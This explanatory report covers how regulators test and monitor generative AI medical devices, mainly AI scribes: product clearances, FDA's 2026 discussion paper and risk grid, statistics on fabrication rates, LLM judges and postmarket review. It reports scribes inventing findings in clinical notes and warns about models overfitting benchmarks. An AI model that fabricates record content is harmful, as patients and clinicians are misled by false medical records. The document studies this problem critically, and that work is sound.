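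If a notified body was involved, its four-digit number appears beside the CE mark. It is much harder for a buyer to find out what the body checked. EU law requires manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices, but not for other software. FDA's documents on UpDoc are thin, but they disclose the predicate, the kinds of test and the lack of a clinical study. For an LLM product in class IIa or IIb in the EU, the public may have little beyond the certificate and the company's announcement. Hospitals can still ask the manufacturer for its clinical evaluation, and should ask whether it included a count of fabrications.

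The table sets out the products and who has checked them.

| Product | Function | Status | Who checked what |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Collects patients' data by voice, chat or keypad and gives insulin doses computed from a clinician's plan | FDA 510(k) clearance, December 2025 | FDA reviewed software, cybersecurity and usability evidence; no clinical testing |
| NextMR | Generates images of bone from MRI | FDA 510(k) clearance, announced October 2026 | FDA reviewed it against a predicate |
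| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks suspected abnormalities, writes no report | FDA 510(k) clearance, announced September 2026 | FDA reviewed it against a predicate |
| Aidoc triage software | Flags scans that may be urgent, writes no report | FDA clearance, 2026 | FDA reviewed the triage function |
| Cognita CXR | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, March 2026 | The company reports preliminary internal data; designation is not a finding of safety |
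| Aidoc First Read | Drafts chest X-ray report text | Breakthrough designation, June 2026 | FDA granted the designation only |
| Harrison.ai draft reporting | Drafts radiology reports from images and records | Breakthrough designation, November 2026; investigational use only | The company reports a pilot study and internal tests |
| Dexcom's generative feature | Gives wellness recommendations from glucose data | No FDA submission | The company judged that it needed no review |
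| Scribes in class I | Draft clinical notes | Self-declared CE or UKCA mark | The manufacturer assessed its own product |

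## How to test a device whose outputs cannot all be listed

The public documents on UpDoc and on the products that draft radiology reports give no fabrication rate. One likely reason is that regulators have not decided how manufacturers should measure it.

Conventional detection software is much easier to score than a generative model. Suppose a program looks for fractures on 1,000 X-rays, 200 of which show one. It marks 180 of those 200, so its sensitivity is 90%. It wrongly marks 40 of the other 800, so its specificity is 95%.

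A tester can still list the facts that a scribe's note should contain and count the missing ones, which measures omission. But specificity has no equivalent for a scribe. Calculating it requires a known number of negative cases, such as the 800 X-rays without a fracture in the test set, and nobody can count the things a scribe could have invented about the man with chest pain but didn't. Researchers instead divide the number of fabrications by the number of sentences or notes.

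Comparing the draft with a model answer isn't enough, because a good note can be worded in many ways. When FDA consulted its advisers in 2024, it mentioned two automatic measures for generated text. One compares the text with a reference version, but "pain spreads to arm" and "no pain spreads to arm" share nearly all their words despite their opposite meanings. The other is perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. "No radiation to arm or jaw" is very predictable in a note about chest pain, so it would score well whether or not anybody had asked the patient about it.

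### What 300 clean notes would prove

Suppose a manufacturer tests its scribe on 300 notes and the reviewers find no fabrications. If the true share of notes with a fabrication is *p*, the chance of 300 clean notes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

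If a test of 300 notes finds no fabrications, the true rate could still be about 1%. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* clean cases. At a rate of 1%, a GP with 25 scribed notes a day would get a fabrication about every four working days. To bring the limit down to one note in 1,000, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 clean notes.

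Even the 1% limit applies only to notes like those in the test. If all 300 came from quiet consultations in English between two people, they are weak evidence about a visit with an interpreter and three relatives in the room. The formula also assumes that the notes are independent. If the manufacturer made ten drafts from each of 30 recordings, and drafts of the same recording tended to share faults, the effective sample size would be closer to 30 and the limit closer to 10%. If reviewers miss half the fabrications, the limit roughly doubles.

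A scribe is unlikely to produce 300 notes without a fabrication. At the 11.5% rate that physicians in the Davis pilot reported, the chance would be about one in 10¹⁶. A realistic test would find some fabrications and give a range for the true rate. For example, 30 faulty notes out of 300 would suggest a rate between about 7% and 14%.

Comparing two versions of a product takes far more work. A manufacturer would need about 2,300 notes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious fabrications from 2% of notes to 1%. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors check every sentence, and few companies would pay to have thousands of notes checked that way each time they changed a prompt.

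### From the 2024 advisory committee to the 2026 discussion paper

In its briefing for its advisory committee in November 2024, FDA wrote that uncertainty about the limits of a device's output can make it difficult to confirm the bounds of its intended use. This is a legal problem as well as a statistical one, because intended use largely determines a device's risk class, and FDA may then struggle to decide which requirements apply.

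At the meeting, Dr Badano described three ways to evaluate generative tools: benchmarking on standard datasets, evaluation by experts, and evaluation by another model. FDA's minutes record a warning that benchmarking risks overfitting, where a developer tunes a product until it does well on the test, but the product doesn't get better at the job.

The committee wanted manufacturers to report sensitivity and specificity for diagnostic devices. Its longer list for generative devices included hallucination rates, repeatability, the severity of errors, estimates of uncertainty, and results from stress tests and unusual cases. Members considered a trained human in the loop essential for safety, but thought training clinicians would not be enough by itself. The published summary gives no maximum acceptable rate for fabrication.

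A second meeting, in November 2025, covered digital mental health devices. FDA then published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and FDA states that it is not meant to communicate proposed expectations for the evidence in future applications. It contains 26 questions, and a spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the answers would inform future guidance.

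That guidance may be slow to arrive. Covington points out that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later. In the meantime, FDA made policy through individual decisions. It accepted the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. FDA could do something similar for fabrication by writing a testing requirement into the first De Novo grant for a device that drafts clinical text.

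### The risk grid

FDA's paper starts with a grid for judging how risky a generative function is. The horizontal axis shows how independently the function acts, from giving information that doesn't direct an action, such as a cardiovascular risk score, to giving information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The vertical axis shows how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

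Some of FDA's examples, which Innolitics reproduces, show that the two axes are largely separate. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain is high, though both only give information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

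Four products show how the grid might work in practice.

| Product | How independently it acts | Harm from relying on a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.ai's draft radiology reports | Mostly non-directive information for a radiologist, more directive if the draft recommends a follow-up scan | Potentially severe, for example an invented or missed tumour |
| UpDoc's insulin app | Directs the patient to take a particular dose | High, though the clinician's dose limits reduce it |
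| Limbic's therapy software, Unpacked | Acts under a clinician's supervision | Closer to limited |
| Doctronic's prescription renewals | Acts alone | Depends on the drug |

Limbic's placement comes from Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, which says the product's contraindications and clinician oversight keep its potential harm low. The other three placements are inferences from FDA's examples, and the companies might dispute them.

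Several factors can move a product on the grid. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists use by patients, who may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable, and use by generalists instead of specialists. A chatbot can also become more directive during a long conversation. It may start by explaining angina and, ten messages later, tell the user that an ambulance isn't necessary. In FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive.

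The grid does not account for how often a product is wrong. Two products that draft radiology reports would fall in the same square even if one invented a finding in one of every ten reports and the other in one of every thousand. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with the standard method for medical device risk, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. On this reading, independence stands in for probability, because wrong outputs are more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees the software.

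That makes sense only as far as the oversight works. Clinicians in the discharge summary trial caught some types of error far more often than others, so supervision can provide very different levels of protection. Covington also notes that FDA does not say how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III.

### The ten benchmarking elements

FDA proposes testing generative devices in two stages before sale. The first is benchmarking, in which the manufacturer runs the product on many prepared cases without involving patients. The law firm WSGR stresses that FDA would assess the product as users will get it, because prompts, retrieval, safeguards and the interface can all change how a model performs. Asgari and colleagues' results strongly support this, because fabrication rates differed widely between set-ups of the same GPT-4 model.

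The paper has ten elements, from which FDA would choose according to a device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What FDA would want to test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising and escalating emergencies | Delay, false reassurance, sending too many or too few people for urgent care |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Manipulation by users, drift in long conversations, refusing too much |
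| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, completeness of possible diagnoses, settling on one too early |
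| Clinical proficiency | Numbers and measurements | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, automation bias |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy |
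| Agentic | Planning and carrying out tasks | Recognising tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps |

None of the ten is named after fabrication, although the 2024 committee specifically asked for hallucination rates. Three of them bear on it directly.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it marks 100 statements as 90% certain, about 90 should be correct. For the chest pain note, good calibration might mean writing "radiation: not discussed" or highlighting the phrase as doubtful. A developer can't just use the model's token probabilities as its stated confidence, because such a common phrase can get a high probability whatever the recording contains.

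**Task fidelity.** Most of what FDA wants to test under this heading is medical knowledge, at least in Innolitics' summary. A scribe can have all of that knowledge and still fabricate. The phrase about radiation, for example, reflects good knowledge of what doctors ask patients with chest pain. For a scribe, fidelity should mean above all that the recording supports each statement in the note, and the test should count those it doesn't support.

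**Reproducibility.** Repeated runs are an easy way to expose occasional fabrications. If a scribe adds the invented GTN spray to one draft in ten, a single run will probably miss it, but 20 runs on the same recording have an 88% chance of showing it at least once. Repetition does not help expose a fabrication that appears in every draft.

FDA also suggests that manufacturers fix their test methods and pass marks in advance, base their scoring on guidelines or expert-validated criteria, and use judges who are independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The paper lists three weaknesses of public benchmarks. The model may have seen the questions in training (contamination), most products may already score near the maximum (saturation), and the cases may not resemble real patients.

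Contamination is a realistic worry for scribes because three of the research teams that counted errors used the same mock UK consultations. FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret, which would help with both contamination and overfitting. It also asks about synthetic data and simulated patients, which would make large tests affordable. However, an AI-generated patient who speaks in complete sentences is a poor test of how a scribe handles patients who mumble or answer with a nod.

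Lenz thinks FDA's paper skipped a more basic question, which is how a manufacturer should write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Pass marks should come from those requirements. For a scribe, the manufacturer would have to decide in advance whether "stable angina" is a fabrication when the GP named no diagnosis. Vachhani and colleagues' results show how much the measured fabrication rate can depend on that decision.

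### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks that the device also works in realistic conditions. FDA describes five methods, in rough order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic, but nobody there sees its output.
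3. With standardised patients, trained actors play the same cases for each test.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing its source.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, researchers follow patients and clinicians who use the device.

FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. For detecting fabrication, the best method may be one lower on the list. When actors follow a script, reviewers know exactly what was said and can confidently identify an invented symptom. A shadow deployment includes real patients, accents and interruptions, but reviewers need recordings to check the notes against, which raises privacy questions.

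Neither method shows what clinicians do with the drafts. WSGR reports that FDA recognises this and notes that, for some uses, testers should assess the human and the AI as a team. Results for the team can differ greatly from results for the AI alone. Suppose one scribe fabricates in 10% of notes and clinicians catch 82% of the faulty ones, so 1.8% of signed notes contain a fabrication. A second scribe fabricates in only 5% of notes, but its users have come to trust it and catch only half of the faulty ones, so 2.5% of signed notes contain a fabrication.

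These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a manufacturer that wants to rely on clinician review as a safeguard should have to test it. The published randomised trials of scribes barely tested this safeguard.

Sample size is also unresolved. According to Innolitics, FDA concedes that these studies may not be large enough to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how manufacturers should choose the number of cases. Lenz expects sample size to be the main difficulty, since the methods have precedents. Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially the same as the verification and validation that device makers already do.

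### What to compare the device with

For outputs with no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. It also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with what patients would get without it, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care.

The choice of comparator could decide whether a product passes. In the vendor study by Palm and colleagues, 20% of physicians' own notes contained hallucinations. A new scribe with hallucinations in 15% of its notes would do better than those physicians, but a panel that had listened to the recordings would still reject every invented symptom.

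A median clinician seems a fair standard for suggestions, such as which diagnoses to consider, because competent doctors differ. It is less suitable for fabrication, because reviewers can check most statements against the recording without asking what an average doctor would have written. Software errors also reach more patients. A popular scribe that routinely writes "chest clear" when nobody has listened to the chest affects patients in thousands of clinics, whereas a doctor who does this affects only their own.

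### Language models as judges

Having another LLM check the notes could cost less than human review. FDA doesn't rule this out, but says the reviewer would still have to be independent of the manufacturer and the model developer "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, has argued for this since 2024. It suggests that experts could annotate 1,000 reports, train or tune a judge on them, and let the judge handle the next 9,000. The method can work if the experts also measure the judge's mistakes. Suppose they find that it flags 90% of notes with a fabrication and 5% of clean notes, and it then flags 12% of the 9,000. The estimated share of notes with a fabrication is:

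(0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 8.2%

Rare errors are much harder to measure this way. If only 1% of notes contain a dangerous fabrication, the same judge flags about 5.9% of notes, and about 85% of those flags are false alarms. If the judge's false alarm rate is really 4% or 6% instead of 5%, the estimated fabrication rate could be anywhere from zero to just over 2%. People would still have to check the flagged notes, but that is much less work than reading all 9,000.

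High agreement between an LLM grader and its human auditors can also mislead. Innolitics has proposed that auditors should accept more than 95% of the grader's judgments. If fewer than one note in 20 contains a fabrication, a grader that marked every note clean would meet that standard.

The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Fox and colleagues' model confirmed far more errors when they reworded its instruction, so a manufacturer that could choose the wording after seeing the results could pick whichever version favored its device. FDA's suggestion to fix methods in advance would prevent this. Using a judge from a different company may not prevent shared blind spots, however, because models from different developers learn from similar medical text. The judge may fail to flag "no radiation to arm or jaw" when the scribe's model adds it.

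### Does the comparison with licensing doctors hold?

In its press release, FDA says that the way physicians are trained and evaluated inspired the approach "at a high level". According to Lenz, the approach borrows from medical training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. According to Innolitics, FDA cites three academic proposals: a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA (2026), an article by Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum (2026), and one by Freyer and colleagues in Nature Medicine (2025).

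Medical examiners can't test a doctor on every case she might meet, so they test her on a sample and license her to treat the rest. Nobody can test a generative device on every input either, and sampling is the only practical alternative.

It is less clear that a good result on the sample predicts good practice. The assumption is reasonable for a doctor, because someone who can explain why spreading chest pain matters has usually learned to ask about it, and wouldn't normally record an answer she never heard. A language model can answer medical questions well and still be unfaithful to its source. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023. GPT-4, released the same year, still wrote fabrications, some of them serious, into the notes in Asgari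 and colleagues' study.

The set-ups in that study that fabricated most and least would have received the same score on an exam of GPT-4 alone. A benchmark in which the finished scribe turns recordings into notes should predict fabrication much better, since it is a sample of the actual job.

Even such a result may not carry over to real clinics. In the London evaluation of Tortus AI's scribe, ratings of clinic notes improved greatly when actors played the patients, but not consistently with real patients. The raters disagreed a lot, so this is only a warning sign. A proper test would score several scribes on one benchmark, count the fabrications in signed notes from clinics that use them, and check whether both measures rank the scribes in the same order.

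Generative devices also get less supervised practice than new doctors do. Senior doctors watch a new doctor for years and correct many of her mistakes before they reach patients. A few weeks of shadow deployment and the staged authorisation that Britain's national commission recommended are partial equivalents. But in ordinary use, the scribe is supervised by a busy clinician who has about a minute to read the draft. A doctor's exam also tests the person who will treat patients, whereas a software company can replace the model after the test.

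Doctors can lose their licences for inventing findings, which presumably makes them more careful. Software can't be deterred this way, so any deterrent has to target the company that makes it.

An AI scribe can process 3,000 test consultations overnight and repeat a single consultation 20 times without remembering the earlier attempts, which no doctor could do in an exam. Regulators can therefore reasonably ask a manufacturer for far more test cases than a medical student would face, as long as somebody can afford to have the results marked.

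### Responses from industry, clinicians and patients

FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and device companies took part.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them, because manufacturers could otherwise describe similar devices differently. It also worries that if a small change in a product's description greatly increased the testing required, companies would design products to avoid crossing that boundary instead of to address the risk. This concern is fair, since FDA's existing rules for decision support already give developers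 a reason to consider how urgent or specific their software's advice appears.

The Chamber opposes any assumption that software for patients is riskier than software for professionals. Patient apps do vary in risk, since one that collects information to discuss at a later appointment is much safer than one that tells the patient to change a dose today. But FDA's reason for caution applies particularly to fabrication, because a patient who gets false medical advice often has nothing to check it against, whereas a GP can compare "relieved by GTN spray" with her memory of the consultation.

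The Chamber dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather test whether a product performs particular tasks safely, and report where it doesn't. This would suit fabrication well, because the number of unsupported statements a product puts in a cardiology letter can be measured, unlike its general competence in cardiology. The Chamber also asks FDA for examples of when a shadow deployment would provide enough evidence.

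Some lawyers also question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the US, states license doctors, so comparing devices to doctors may invite that challenge.

Clinicians' groups concentrated on responsibility, arguing that technology companies should answer for the safety and performance of generative devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for oversight in proportion to risk.

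The clinicians have a good case that manufacturers should do the testing before sale, since a hospital can't rerun a product 20 times on 300 recordings with the prompts and model settings in view. It is harder to hold the manufacturer wholly responsible once a clinician has signed a note, particularly if the company's tests assumed a careful reader. Testing the clinician and the software together would at least show both sides how well that assumption holds.

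### Britain's AI Airlock

MHRA is approaching the problem by trying out regulatory methods on individual products in its AI Airlock, a supervised trial scheme. FDA has instead published a general framework for comment before applying it to any product.

A scheme like this is well suited to practical questions, such as whether reviewers can agree on which sentences in a note lack support, or whether a small company can lawfully obtain enough real recordings. It is less suited to setting a maximum fabrication rate, because a handful of products can't represent all the scribes in use, and scribes that only summarise would not have to meet a device standard.

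## How to detect fabrication after a product is in use

An AI scribe that does well on 3,000 test consultations may do worse in a clinic where the microphone sits behind a printer and half the patients bring a relative to interpret. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment, FDA acknowledged that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. These tests provide a baseline but don't predict how a device will behave as the patients, staff and software around it change.

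Regulators already run systems for catching problems after sale. They built them for devices whose failures somebody notices.

### What incident reports record

In the United States, a manufacturer must tell FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too, but the rules exempt doctors' own offices, where many scribes are used. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. FDA publishes device reports in a searchable database called MAUDE.

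EU manufacturers report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. These include incidents that might have led to death or a serious decline in health, even if nobody was hurt. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. In principle, this trend reporting suits fabrication well, because one false sentence is rarely serious but a doubling of false sentences could be. However, a manufacturer can detect a doubling only if it knows the earlier rate.

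The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a monitoring plan and to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, rather than simply wait for complaints. For medical devices, this duty starts in August 2028, along with the Act's other high-risk requirements.

In Britain, manufacturers report problems with their devices to the MHRA, and patients and clinicians can report them through the agency's Yellow Card scheme.

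### Why a fabricated sentence rarely gets reported

Suppose the GP doesn't notice the fabricated phrase "no radiation to arm or jaw" in the note about the man with chest pain. A hospital doctor reads it the following week, finds it reassuring and books a routine appointment instead of an urgent one. Four months later the man has a heart attack. The cardiologist who treats him sees nothing unusual in the referral or the delay.

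The fabrication would lead to an incident report only if somebody went back to the GP's note, doubted a plausible sentence, and found out that software wrote it. The man knows that nobody asked him about his arm, but he could help only if he read his record and remembered the appointment. By then the recording may be gone. Even someone who discovered that software wrote the sentence might blame the GP, who signed the note. In the English case of the false diabetes diagnosis, an NHS representative called the problem human error.

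It is also unclear whether a fabrication is a malfunction. Under US law, a device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications or to perform as intended. If the manufacturer's documents state that drafts may contain errors and that a clinician must check them, the manufacturer could argue that a draft with an invented symptom still meets the device's specifications.

Many scribes are outside these systems because the makers of scribes that only summarise generally have no duty under device law to report anything. A search of MAUDE for language model products would also find little, since by FDA's count it has authorised no generative device. An empty search would therefore not indicate how often these products fabricate.

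### The proposals

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper outlines three ways to monitor a generative device, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer could rerun the premarket benchmark, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watch for drift (a change in performance over time). FDA's advisers and commenters have suggested other methods.

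| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Data it needs | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the benchmark | A change in the product | New kinds of patient, and how clinicians use the drafts | The original test cases and pass marks | Manufacturer |
| Clinicians reviewing a sample | Fabrications and omissions in real notes | Rare errors, and whatever the reviewers overlook | Recordings with the matching notes | Manufacturer, or a hospital |
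| Drift detection | A change in patients, inputs or style of output | A fabrication rate that was high from the first day | Usage logs | Manufacturer |
| Automated checking | Unsupported statements in any note | Errors that the checker and the scribe both make | Recordings of every consultation | Manufacturer |
| Corrections and user reports | Errors that somebody noticed | Plausible errors | Drafts, signed notes and complaints | Clinics, in staff time |
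| Shared registries | Rare faults and differences between sites | Whatever the sites fail to record | Comparable data from many sites | Hospitals, vendors or professional bodies |

### Rerunning the benchmark

If a manufacturer repeats the same test cases and the score drops by more than chance would explain, the product has probably changed. Repeating the test is the best way to notice that another company has altered the foundation model the product uses, which is why Innolitics has suggested running it every night.

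A manufacturer could easily run 300 recordings through a scribe overnight, but marking the results is harder, and in practice another model would have to do most of it. Nightly testing at the usual 5% threshold would also produce about 18 false alarms a year for an unchanged product, so the manufacturer would need to set a stricter threshold or act only after two alarms in a row.

Rerunning a test can't show what happens to patients unlike those in it. Dr Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics told FDA's advisory committee in 2024 that a model could write synthetic test cases to match each hospital. That might help with local drug names or common conditions. It would help less with problems that developers are unlikely to think of simulating, such as a microphone placed behind a printer.

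### Reviewing a sample

Sampling uses real consultations, so it comes closest to telling a hospital what it wants to know. Fabrications are usually plausible, so reviewers need to compare each note with what was said. If the clinic or vendor deletes recordings once the clinician signs the note, reviewers can only judge whether it is plausible.

Dr Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, an American radiology company, described a large review of this kind to the committee in November 2024, according to minutes released by the FDA. A panel of radiologists reviewed 3,000 reports in which software had drafted the impression, the short conclusion of a radiology report. They found a clinically significant error in 4.8% of the drafted impressions. The errors included wrong numbers, the wrong side of the body, unsuitable recommendations, missed findings and other hallucinations.

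After radiologists had edited the drafts, the error rate fell to 1% according to one passage of the minutes and 0.5% according to another. Review therefore removed between 79% and 90% of the errors. A hospital would want to know which error rate is correct, because a rate of 1% leaves twice as many errors in signed reports as a rate of 0.5%.

Dr Dale Webster of Google told the same meeting that checking generated text takes human judgement, which makes large-scale monitoring slow and expensive.

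### How many notes reviewers must read

Suppose earlier testing showed that 1% of a scribe's notes contain a serious fabrication, and reviewers want to notice if the share doubles to 2%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching the rise. The number of notes they must check is:

*n* = [1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)]² ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 792

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In round terms, reviewers need 800 notes. They should find about eight faulty ones if nothing has changed and about 16 if the rate has doubled. A sensible threshold is 13, which an unchanged scribe would reach about 6% of the time and a scribe with a doubled rate about 81% of the time. (Comparing two versions before sale takes far more notes, because there the manufacturer has to estimate both rates.)

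If two GPs at a small clinic each use the scribe for 25 consultations a day, the clinic produces 800 notes in 16 working days. A reviewer who listens to a ten-minute recording for each note needs 133 hours, and no small clinic will pay for that every month. If the clinic reviews one note in 20, it will take 320 working days, well over a year, to review 800. By then, at the doubled rate, the scribe would have put serious fabrications into about 320 drafts.

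If 10,000 clinicians use a national vendor's scribe at the same pace, 800 notes are about one in 310 of those produced in a single day. Reviewing them takes 133 hours, a minor expense for the vendor. The vendor can therefore detect a change in the overall rate within days, while the clinic can barely detect one at all.

However, the vendor's average can hide problems in particular types of consultation or at particular hospitals. Suppose serious fabrications rise from 1% to 10% in consultations with an interpreter, which make up 2% of the total. The overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.18%, and a random sample of 800 notes would include about 16 from those consultations, so the vendor would have to sample them separately. Checking each hospital to the same standard would also require 800 notes per hospital. For 500 hospitals, that means 400,000 notes and about 67,000 hours of listening.

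Reviewers can also miss fabrications. If they miss half the serious ones, they will find about eight faulty notes in 800 when a scribe's rate has doubled to 2%, the same number they would expect at 1% if they missed none. They would reach the threshold of 13 only about 6% of the time. If they know that they miss half, they can lower the threshold, but they then need about 1,600 notes to detect the doubling as reliably. The review manager could estimate how many they miss by adding notes with planted errors to the sample.

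Repeating the check makes a false alarm more likely. Twelve monthly samples of 800 notes would give a slightly more than 50% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. FDA asked in its 2025 request what should trigger a more intensive evaluation. For a scribe, one alarm seems enough to justify reading another 800 notes, but not withdrawing the product.

### Watching for drift

FDA's committee recommended comparing each site's data with the data used to train the model. The maker of a scribe built on another company's foundation model may not have the training data, but it could compare each site's data with its own premarket test cases. For example, if consultations with interpreters jumped, the maker would look more closely before anyone found a faulty note.

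The output can drift as well. A vendor could track the length of notes, the share with a physical examination section, or how often notes from telephone consultations include one. The last would be a particularly useful warning of fabrication, since a clinician can't listen to a chest over the phone.

Software can become unnecessary even if it hasn't changed. Dr Christopher Longhurst described a chest X-ray tool for COVID-19 at UC San Diego Health that at first influenced decisions in 20% of cases. It lost its relevance as laboratory tests improved, and the hospital stopped using it in 2020.

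Drift detection takes little work because a computer can do it from logs. But it measures changes in a device's output, not whether the notes are true. If an AI scribe has fabricated "heart sounds normal" at the same rate since it went on sale, drift detection will show no change.

### Checking notes against recordings automatically

Webster said in 2024 that automated systems could not yet evaluate generated text on this scale. Models have improved a lot since then, and Fox and colleagues relied on AI reviewers for their 2026 audit. Innolitics reports that FDA is now asking whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some monitoring.

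Suppose an automated checker is as accurate as the LLM judge in the premarket example, catching 90% of faulty notes and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. If the true rate of serious fabrication rises from 1% to 2%, the share of notes it flags rises from 5.85% to 6.7%. With 250,000 notes a day, the national vendor would see that difference within a day. But the flagged share would rise by about the same amount if the true rate stayed at 1% and the checker's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 5.9%, perhaps because doctors had started using a new template.

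People can tell whether the scribe has got worse by reading flagged notes. If it has, the share of flags that are genuine rises from about 15% to 27%, which reviewers can detect by checking roughly 70 flagged notes instead of 800 random ones. Having software read every note and clinicians check a few of its findings looks like the most practical arrangement available.

It still depends on the checker's blind spots staying constant. If the scribe starts to invent a kind of detail that the checker accepts as normal, neither the flags nor the 70 notes will reveal it, so a small random sample is still necessary. A checker that reads only the transcript will also pass every misheard drug name. One that listens to the audio avoids this, but someone must then store recordings of consultations for at least a few days and tell patients about it.

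### Corrections and complaints

When a clinician deletes a sentence from a draft, the vendor gets a sign that the sentence may have been wrong. FDA's advisers discussed tracking these corrections, and Dr Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, favoured continuous monitoring at each site.

Dr Peter Elkin, a committee member, cautioned that one clinician's correction may not be right. Doctors also change wording to suit their taste, and a vendor would have to separate those edits from corrections of real errors. A bigger problem is that the number of corrections depends on both how often the scribe fabricates and how often clinicians notice. Suppose a scribe fabricates in 5% of notes, and clinicians catch 80% of the faulty notes in their first month but only 40% a year later. Corrected fabrications fall from 4% of notes to 2%, which looks like an improvement, while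 fabrications in signed notes rise from 1% to 3%.

Patients can catch errors that clinicians have stopped looking for. Dr Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, asked the committee for a structured way for patients to report errors in generated content, and for people responsible for dealing with those errors. She also wanted patients to have access to the outputs, since they can't report errors in content they haven't seen. Many patients don't know whether their clinician used an AI scribe, so they would not think to attribute an error to one.

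Error reports are best at revealing kinds of error that nobody had thought to test for. They can't show how often errors occur, because the number of reports depends on how many people noticed a mistake and reported it. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, said in comments covered by MedTech Dive that patients often experience a device's mistake as an extra visit, an extra test or confusion about a changed plan, and that standard reporting measures rarely count these.

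### Shared registries

A serious fault that affects one note in 10,000 would turn up about once every 200 working days in the clinic with two GPs, who would probably take it for a fluke. If a hundred such clinics recognised these faults and reported them to one registry, it would receive a case about every two days. Dreyer told the committee that registries such as those of the American College of Radiology can assess AI consistently across hospitals. The committee wanted the results sent back to community hospitals, possibly through a nonprofit body.

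Pooling only works if the sites count the same thing. A registry would have to set rules for inferred diagnoses and grading severity, and train people at every site to apply them.

A registry might also show that a product works well in one hospital and badly in another. Committee member Dr Thomas Radman asked whether poor results at a single site should lead to a full recall. Dreyer thought FDA might instead consider giving hospitals that deploy AI their own responsibilities.

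### Who should do the monitoring

FDA received more than 100 comments on its 2025 request, and each group tended to assign the work of monitoring to somebody else. According to MedTech Dive, the device industry association AdvaMed thought existing quality rules already provided strong mechanisms for surveillance and warned against duplicating them. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports the same view from other industry groups. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes AdvaMed making a similar argument about generative AI after the 2024 meeting. The American College of Radiology disagreed and asked FDA to update its routes to market.

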